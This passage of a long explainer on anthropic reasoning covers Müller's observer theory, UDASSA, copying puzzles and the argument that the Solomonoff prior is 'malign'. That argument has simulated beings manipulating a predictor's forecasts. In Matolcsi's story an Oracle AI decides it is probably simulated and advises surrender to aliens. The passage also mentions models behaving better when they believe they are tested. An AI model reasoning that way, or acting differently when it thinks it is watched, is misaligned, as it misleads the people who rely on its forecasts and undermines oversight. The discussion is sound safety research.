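The treatment of death also depends on the postulate. Suppose a meteorite has a 99% chance of hitting Bob. Alice will probably see him die, but Bob's state must always have a successor, so the branches in which he dies don't affect his own chances. The formula excludes them by rescaling, which discards the weight of programs that print nothing more. For Solomonoff's predictor, rescaling was only a harmless convenience. Müller assumes that another bit always arrives, which amounts to assuming "subjective immortality".

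It isn't clear what Bob would experience next. If he has too little chance of surviving in Alice's world, other programs determine his future and he leaves that world. Müller suspects that Bob survives with all his memories only because the model doesn't include forgetting, and speculates that in a better model Bob would lose most of them and start again.

### Experiences without a world behind them

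Christiano's version of UDASSA also begins with the observer. A thinker that uses Solomonoff induction will find that the shortest explanation of its data describes a universe and a place in it. People usually then conclude that this universe is real and causes their experiences. Christiano leaves out this step and takes a probability distribution over experiences as basic.

| | What is basic | What has a probability | What a world is |
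|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter | A universe with observers in it | A universe together with a place in it | The thing that contains us |
| Christiano | Experiences | Each experience | Usually part of an experience's shortest description |
| Müller | Observer states | Each possible next state | A computation that approximates an observer's chances |

All three can lead to the same forecast, M(xa)/M(x) or its rescaled version, if the predictor keeps every program that fits its data. The three differ over whether the forecast can be wrong. If there is a real world with law μ, Solomonoff's predictor starts without knowing μ and may lose up to K(μ) bits more than someone who knew it. If Müller is right, P is the law, and no other forecasts can do better on average. An observer's earliest data should then resemble the output of a randomly chosen program, and only later follow something like the laws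 of physics. This would be hard to check, because anyone able to do science already has a long record of data.

### Remaining the original

UDASSA's weights don't determine which moments can follow the present one or how likely each is. In Müller's model, one state can follow another only if its record begins with the earlier state's record. Christiano doesn't offer such a rule or claim to understand what makes someone continue to exist.

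Dai's double-copying case, in which experimenters copy you on Monday and copy the copy on Tuesday, shows why the rule matters. On Sunday, should you expect to end up as the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3? We can see how the two answers conflict if we assume that the experimenters tell everyone who they are each evening, and that all moments on the same evening have equal weight.

| | Original | First copy | Second copy |
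|---|---|---|---|
| Monday evening | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Tuesday evening | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each row is a reasonable answer to the question "Who am I now?", asked just before the announcement, but the rows can't both be forecasts made on Sunday. Anyone who is the original on Monday is still the original on Tuesday, so a Sunday forecast should give the same probability for both days. For the probability to fall from 1/2 to 1/3, the Monday original would need a one-in-three chance of turning into a copy overnight. That can't happen, because both Tuesday copies remember hearing on Monday that they were a copy.

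A rule for transitions avoids the conflict, because probabilities multiply along each path:

P(original on Tuesday) = P(original on Monday) × 1

If you are equally likely to hear "original" or "copy" on Monday, the original has probability 1/2 and the two copies have 1/4 each. An answer of 1/3 is also consistent, but only if your chance of hearing "original" on Monday is already 1/3. Monday's chances would then depend on what the experimenters plan to do on Tuesday. If they planned to make a million copies of the copy, you would have to be nearly certain on Sunday of hearing "copy" the next day. This makes 1/2 the more natural answer.

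Someone who accepts only weights can reject the question by arguing that no fact determines which later person is you. Jones and Müller imagine beings who reproduce by splitting in two, and suggest that these beings might speak of persons less as things that last. That may be the right view of persons, but on Sunday the predictor still has to forecast whether the next announcement it hears will be "original" or "copy".

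Müller's postulate requires a consistent answer but doesn't specify which one. The announcement could be a single bit, and for any given state and almost any probability, there is a universal machine that assigns the next bit that probability. Only statements that hold for every machine count as predictions, so the theory makes none about a single copying. The bit model leaves a duplicated person without a prediction, which is what Müller criticized physics for doing.

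The theory does make a prediction if the copying never ends. Suppose the experimenters copy everyone every night and tell them each morning whether they are an original. After n nights there are 2^n people, and only one has been the original every time. If we count people equally, your chance of being that person is 2^−n, which after 50 nights is about one in a quadrillion. But "I have always been the original" is a regularity of the kind covered by Müller's first theorem, so for every machine its chance never falls below some fixed positive number, whose size depends on the machine. If an instruction to follow the original takes 20 bits, this number is about one in a million.

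After 50 nights, the person who has always been the original might take this as strong evidence for Müller's theory. It could not persuade anyone else, because both theories imply that such a person exists.

### Whether ordinary physics supports the exotic claims

The choice of machine also matters outside copying experiments. Taken literally, the postulate doesn't predict that tomorrow's sky will look normal, because some contrived machine gives a different answer for the state you are in now. Müller replies that we should expect only long-run statements from such a theory. But the conclusion about Boltzmann brains concerns what someone in one particular state will see next. Any ordinary machine favours that conclusion by a very large margin, but relying on the margin requires a reason to exclude the contrived machines, and the postulate doesn't provide one.

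Müller also argues that a single rule covers both ordinary and exotic situations, so its success where we can check it is a reason to trust it where we can't. But given enough data, the rule would agree with any computable physics. A rival theory with a real world, computable laws and a preference for short programs predicts the same observations, so those observations don't favour either theory. Yet the rival may have quite different implications for copying and death. Müller explains why laws are simple without first assuming a world, but Hutter's preference for short programs also favours simple laws.

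A derivation of quantum theory would be better evidence, and Müller has a preliminary result. Physicists measure the correlation between distant particles with a quantity that can't exceed 2 if the results have an ordinary common cause, but can reach about 2.83 in quantum theory. Müller considers an observer who sometimes loses her latest memory and returns to an earlier state. She remembers only some runs of the experiment, and those runs can show a correlation above 2. In the worked example, however, it reaches 4, which is more than quantum theory allows. The argument also needs a version of his theory that includes forgetting, which doesn't exist yet.

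*Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), by another author, has since toned down its claims for similar reasons. The revised text says that the original sometimes presented proposed solutions as established results, equated algorithmic probabilities with quantum ones too directly, and made claims about personal identity that don't follow from the postulates. It now describes the theory as an active research programme.

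Müller suggests that people could test the exotic predictions privately by undergoing the experiments themselves. Everyone will eventually undergo one such experiment when they die, although Müller concedes that they may have forgotten by then what they were testing.

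## Predictors that may be inside a simulation

The universal distribution gives weight to every program that prints the predictor's data, however indirectly. In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that some of the most heavily weighted programs simulate a world whose inhabitants copy the predictor's data on purpose. The inhabitants would keep copying until an important forecast is due, then change their output to influence that forecast. People who accept the argument call the universal distribution "malign".

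This is a problem of self-location. The ordinary hypothesis is that the data come from the predictor's own sensor, and the rival is that they come from a place in another world where the inhabitants are writing out the same data. The two sources have matched so far but will soon differ, so the forecast depends on how the predictor divides its probability between them.

### How simulated beings could influence a forecast

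*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) begins the argument with the task of predicting what someone will type next. A program could simulate the typist and the room, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and print what the typist types in their simulation. M doesn't penalize slow programs, so only the programs' lengths matter.

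The shortest program can be a roundabout one. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, so the shortest way to write almost any program is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and repeat only the characters of the exec command. The shortest description of our data might similarly describe another world that produces the data.

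Xu's next premise is that very short programs can produce intelligent life. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Specifying the game takes 6 bytes in a suitable language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for an instruction to read a certain cell at regular intervals. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess, since nobody has found such a pattern.

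Some of the inhabitants may gain control of much of their world and discover that its laws are simple. They can then infer that anyone who predicts with M gives their world substantial weight, so their actions affect forecasts made elsewhere. If they care about what happens in other worlds, they have a motive to use this influence. They would work out which places in their world a short program is most likely to read, such as the cells near the starting pattern, and write their message there.

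The message has to match the predictor's data until the important moment, because the predictor deletes any program that gets a bit wrong. Suppose Bob forecasts the colour of his screen every day at noon. On day 1,000, people outside will build a certain machine only if he gives red a probability above 50%. The inhabitants of another world want to prevent this, so their output matches Bob's screen for 999 days and then shows blue. If their program has most of the weight, Bob forecasts blue and nobody builds the machine. Bob deletes the program when the screen turns red, but that is too late to affect the decision.

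Solomonoff's convergence theorem allows this, because it limits the total loss but not when the loss occurs. The program that switched from coin flips to heads needed extra instructions for the switch, which made it longer. Xu argues that the program that switches to blue contains no such instructions, because the switch follows from what the inhabitants want, and the inhabitants result from the laws of their world.

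### Counting the bits

The lengths of the rival program and the ordinary one determine whether the rival outweighs it. In the following example, the figure for our physics is the low end of Hutter's guess, and the other figures are invented.

| | Ordinary program | Rival program |
|---|---|---|
| Physics of our world | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Finding and reading Bob's sensor | 400 | |
| A simple world with intelligent life | | 200 |
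| A place to write that a program will read | | 50 |
| The inhabitants' decision to try | | 20 |
| Their choice of Bob's data to copy | | 40 |
| Total | 16,400 | 16,310 |

The last two rows of bit counts, and the physics in the rival's column, come from the inhabitants' choices. A choice they make with probability 2^−n adds n bits to the description of what they print. If they pick a world to influence at random, favouring simple worlds in the same way as M, picking ours adds 16,000 bits, the same as describing our physics directly. If our world contains about a trillion important forecasts, picking Bob's adds another 40 bits.

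The rival is 90 bits shorter, so it has about 10^27 times as much weight. Bob is almost certain that he will see blue, and he loses 90 bits when the screen turns red.

Describing our physics takes the same number of bits in both columns, so the comparison is between 400 bits and 310. The ordinary program has to pick out Bob's sensor from every place in the universe, including the insides of stars, and turn its physical state into bits. The inhabitants consider only places where someone is about to make an important forecast, and they can work out how the sensor encodes its data, so they need 40 bits where the ordinary program needs 400. This reduction is called the anthropic update because the inhabitants take into account that the string is some predictor's input.

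The saving of 360 bits exceeds the 270 bits for the inhabitants' world, their place to write and their decision to try. If finding and reading the sensor took only 300 bits, the saving would be 260 bits, and the odds would favour the ordinary program by about 1,000 to 1.

Xu estimates the savings from two parts of the update. A world that is simple on one universal machine may be complicated on another, so the inhabitants can ignore predictors whose machines make their world complicated. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use a suitable machine, so ignoring the rest saves 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, ignoring the unimportant ones saves another 10 bits. Without these two savings, choosing Bob's data would take 70 to 80 bits instead of 40. The rival would still be shorter, so most of its advantage in this example comes from looking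 only at predictors.

Xu also points out that the data leading up to an important decision might contain a megabyte of information, while a simple world with life needs at most 1,000 bytes. This difference alone doesn't favour the rival, because the rival also has to reproduce the whole megabyte.

### What the inhabitants would have to know

Cohen (2021), in *Response to “What does the universal prior actually look like?”*, doubts that the inhabitants could find the right place to write. The instructions that run their world are separate from the instructions that print the output, so nothing they observe is evidence of which places the program reads, and intelligence doesn't improve their guess. If there are 80 printing instructions with three possible settings each, a guess has a 1 in 3^80 chance of being right, a penalty of about 127 bits.

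Christiano replies in the comments that the inhabitants don't need to guess the whole combination. They can ignore every rule that reads places beyond their control and write the same message in many other places. They might arrange matter into star-sized clumps, or run experiments at energies that never occur naturally. A short rule could pick out such things more easily than the magnetisation of one spot on a hard drive on Earth. The ordinary program also depends on an arbitrary rule for reading its world, so only the relative length of the two kinds of rule matters. This seems right, but neither Christiano nor Cohen calculates the length of either rule, even for a toy world.

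The inhabitants also appear late in their world's history, so a program that printed from the start would have printed a great deal before they existed. Xu answers that an instruction to start at an enormous number can be short, and that the ordinary program must also specify when Bob's data begin. Christiano adds that a program might print nothing until something happens that only the inhabitants could cause.

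A critic on LessWrong raised a different problem in 2024. Since no program can compute M, the inhabitants of a program can't exactly simulate a world where somebody uses it. They could study a computable approximation, but a plan that works on the approximation may fail on M itself. Any practical approximation would also favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before printing anything is extremely slow.

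Defenders of the argument reply that influencing a forecast doesn't require an exact simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which arguments will impress it without building a copy of it. The critic answers that this doesn't settle how accurate the inhabitants' approximation has to be, or whether small errors stay small when each approximation contains a cruder one.

Until an ideal predictor makes a forecast that affects the world, its data come from ordinary physics, which the inhabitants can simulate. After that, the data depend on what the predictor forecast, so the inhabitants have to guess it. This is easy when the forecast is nearly certain, but not when a small difference in probability would change what people do. The objection therefore gives little protection to the first important forecast and more to later ones.

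The inhabitants of different worlds may also want different things, so their efforts could cancel out. Xu replies that weights fall so quickly with length that the simplest such world may have most of the influence. If a hundred worlds had equal influence, they could agree to each try with 1% probability, and each would lose fewer than 7 bits.

### Making the saving without the inhabitants

Cohen also objects that a program could make the anthropic update directly, by simulating our physics, finding the inputs to important forecasts and printing one of them. Nobody in this program is trying to mislead Bob, so it keeps printing what his screen really shows.

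In the example, such a program needs 16,000 bits for our physics, 40 to pick out Bob's data, and an instruction for recognising important forecasts. It is shorter than the rival if that instruction takes fewer than 270 bits. This limit is hard to meet, because the program must search a simulation of particles for something that counts as making a forecast, and determine whether anything important depends on it. The inhabitants can recognise an important forecast without a definition, and the 200 bits for their world already cover the intelligence they use to do so.

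Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, points out that if the rival's program contained a definition of intelligence, a program that used the same definition to point straight at the predictor would be shorter. Intelligence therefore has to evolve from the other world's laws, and fairly early, since a very late time may take many bits to specify. The inhabitants must also have a lot of computing power and care about worlds they will never visit.

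Wyeth previously rejected Christiano's argument on the grounds that M reasons correctly, so if M gives a high probability to being in a simulation, perhaps we should too. Wyeth now thinks the argument may exploit a real mistake in M's reasoning. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't expect to be running on a computer. Under M, the data might have come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so a program has to use bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to a predictor. But whatever is using M to make forecasts is a predictor, so specifying this should take no bits.

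In a comment on Xu's essay, Kosoy also traces the problem to the missing link between predictor and world. Kosoy imagines someone who wakes without memories in a chalk circle and is told by wizards that they have summoned a godlike being to save their world. The laws of that world are simple, and a simulation wouldn't explain them any better. But the summoned being wonders why they are not a wizard, a milkmaid or some water in the sea. A simulation of the world from the summoned being's point of view would explain this. Kosoy concludes that the problem threatens any sufficiently powerful predictor that favours simple explanations and treats itself as separate from the world, not just one that uses M.

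Wyeth compares this reasoning to an argument for God: you were unlikely to be a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you. The comparison makes the reasoning look suspicious, but Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in Christiano's argument. Wyeth's best guess is that the universal distribution isn't malign in practice, partly because interventions must come at moments with short descriptions. Such moments become rarer over time, although this may take many years to make a difference.

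We can correct the mistake in the example by letting the ordinary program find Bob's sensor in 40 bits, as the inhabitants do. The ordinary program's total then falls to 16,040 bits, 270 fewer than the rival's. With these figures, the rival outweighs the ordinary program only because M doesn't use the fact that its data are a predictor's input.

### Simulations that a better predictor would still face

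A predictor that understood its place in the world could make the anthropic update on its own. But *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that this wouldn't be enough if other civilisations actually build copies of it. Suppose aliens guess the data that a predictor on Earth will receive and feed the same data to many similar predictors. Most predictors with those data then belong to the aliens, who decide what their predictors see next. The copies needn't be simulations, because the aliens could keep real planets as "zoos", with people on them, and use tiny robots to intervene when an important forecast is due.

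In the best-known argument that we might be in a simulation, from 2003, Bostrom concludes that either almost no civilisations become able to run many simulations of people like their ancestors, or almost none of those that become able choose to do so, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* stresses that the argument doesn't show which of the three is true.

Matolcsi (2024) argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that Christiano's argument relies mostly on reasoning of this kind. In Matolcsi's story, people ask a superintelligent Oracle whether humanity's President will, in ten years, approve of going to war with some aliens or of giving in to their demands. By any normal calculation, war would turn out better. But the Oracle reasons that a forecast this important is rare in reality and takes little compute to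 simulate if the simulation contains only the Oracle and its inputs. For every real case there could be millions of simulated ones, so the Oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation.

The Oracle then considers who would run such simulations and why. It concludes that the aliens' values are more common than human values across possible civilisations, so the simulators probably want Oracles to favour the aliens, which they can bring about by showing simulated Oracles a satisfied President after a surrender. The Oracle therefore forecasts that the President will approve of surrendering, and the real humans follow its advice.

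A farmer whose land now belongs to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to fool an Oracle. The farmer can reasonably rely on this argument because he knows that he exists. The Oracle has received only one sentence from him, which a simulation that takes little computation could also contain. As with the astronomer and the ordinary citizen, the farmer and the Oracle can have different first-person probabilities without either making a mistake.

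In Matolcsi's version, the simulators outweigh reality by running many simulations, while in the Solomonoff version one simulation may be enough if it is in a place with a short description. Matolcsi considers the two arguments otherwise the same. But the number of simulations clearly matters only if all observers get equal weight. If the weights are based on description length, the effect of that number depends on how a program finds the observers.

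Dai assumes that each simulation is about as easy to find as the real thing, in a comment that Wyeth quotes. Suppose a world with the same physics as ours, but a different beginning, contains a trillion full-scale copies of our planet. A program for the data then needs one of these two sets of instructions:

physics + our starting conditions + the address of our planet

physics + their starting conditions + the address of one copy

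If the two totals are about equal, each copy has about as much weight as our planet, and together the copies have a trillion times as much. A commenter denies that running a trillion simulations multiplies the weight by a trillion. Either view can be right, as with Beauty's awakenings, depending on whether the shortest program finds a copy by its coordinates or chooses it from a list.

### Forecasts and decisions

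Matolcsi thinks the humans' main mistake was to ask for a probability. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated Oracles for every real one, and the real decision affects a million times as many resources as each simulated one. The Oracle predicts what it will probably observe, so it should give a probability of only about 0.1% to being real. But 99.9% of the resources at stake are in the real world, so someone who wants to use resources well should choose as if the Oracle were real.

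The humans could instead ask the Oracle to forecast on the assumption that it is not in a simulation. This would change the question but not the Oracle's first-person probabilities. It would also require a definition of a simulation, which is hard to give if the aliens could keep the Oracle in a zoo on a real planet instead. *Some problems with making induction benign* considers weighting predictors by how much of the universe they influence, but points out that the aliens could exploit any error in the measure of influence.

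Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people might use an AI's uncertainty about whether it is simulated. In this method, called anthropic capture, an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation tries to act in ways its simulators will reward, according to the EA Forum. The method could work only on an AI that wants something the simulators can provide. A pure predictor does not seek rewards, but simulators can still change its forecasts by changing what it expects to see.

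*What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that an AI worried about powerful simulators has no particular reason to think the simulators care how it treats humans. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes to give it one with a constructed worldview called Simulation Theology. An AI that held this worldview would believe it was always observed and would have reasons of its own to side with humanity. Habdank starts from the premise that current models behave better when they believe someone is testing them.

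### Whether the predictor is making an error

If Bob forecasts blue because of the rival program, whether he has reasoned badly depends partly on which worlds exist. If only the ordinary world exists, the inhabitants of the rival world are fictional, and M has given too much weight to a false hypothesis. If every computable world exists and M's weights correctly measure how much each occurrence of a string counts, most of the weight of Bob's data is in the rival world. Blue is then the right forecast, even though the Bob in the ordinary world will see red.

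A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign* similarly argues that if aliens have probably created actual copies of you who are about to see something strange, it is "entirely rational" to consider that you may be one of them. The same would be true of Bob and Sally if one of their rooms were in an alien zoo.

But the rival program needn't contain a copy of Bob. Its inhabitants only have to write his data where a program will read them, and there may be nobody there to see a screen or make a forecast. M treats this string the same as the one from Bob's sensor, because its hypotheses are about data, not who receives them. Müller's theory and UDASSA accept this, since they identify an observer's experience with a string. Someone who thinks an observer must be a physical thing that uses the data can say that Bob should exclude the rival, unless its inhabitants have also built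 something that thinks as he does.

A computable simulation can't contain an exact copy of an ideal predictor, because no program can compute M. If Bob really computes M and knows it, he also knows that he isn't in any computable simulation. M can't use this knowledge, because all of its hypotheses are computable. On this view, giving most of the probability to the rival is an error with the same origin as the inductor's error of assigning zero probability to its own existence.

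However, Bob may not be able to infer from his data alone that he computes M. A simulated approximation of him could have the same memories and also believe that it computes M. We can rule out the simulation only because we stipulated that Bob is an ideal predictor. A predictor that runs on an ordinary computer could be in a simulation, and the probability it should assign to this depends on how it weights its copies.
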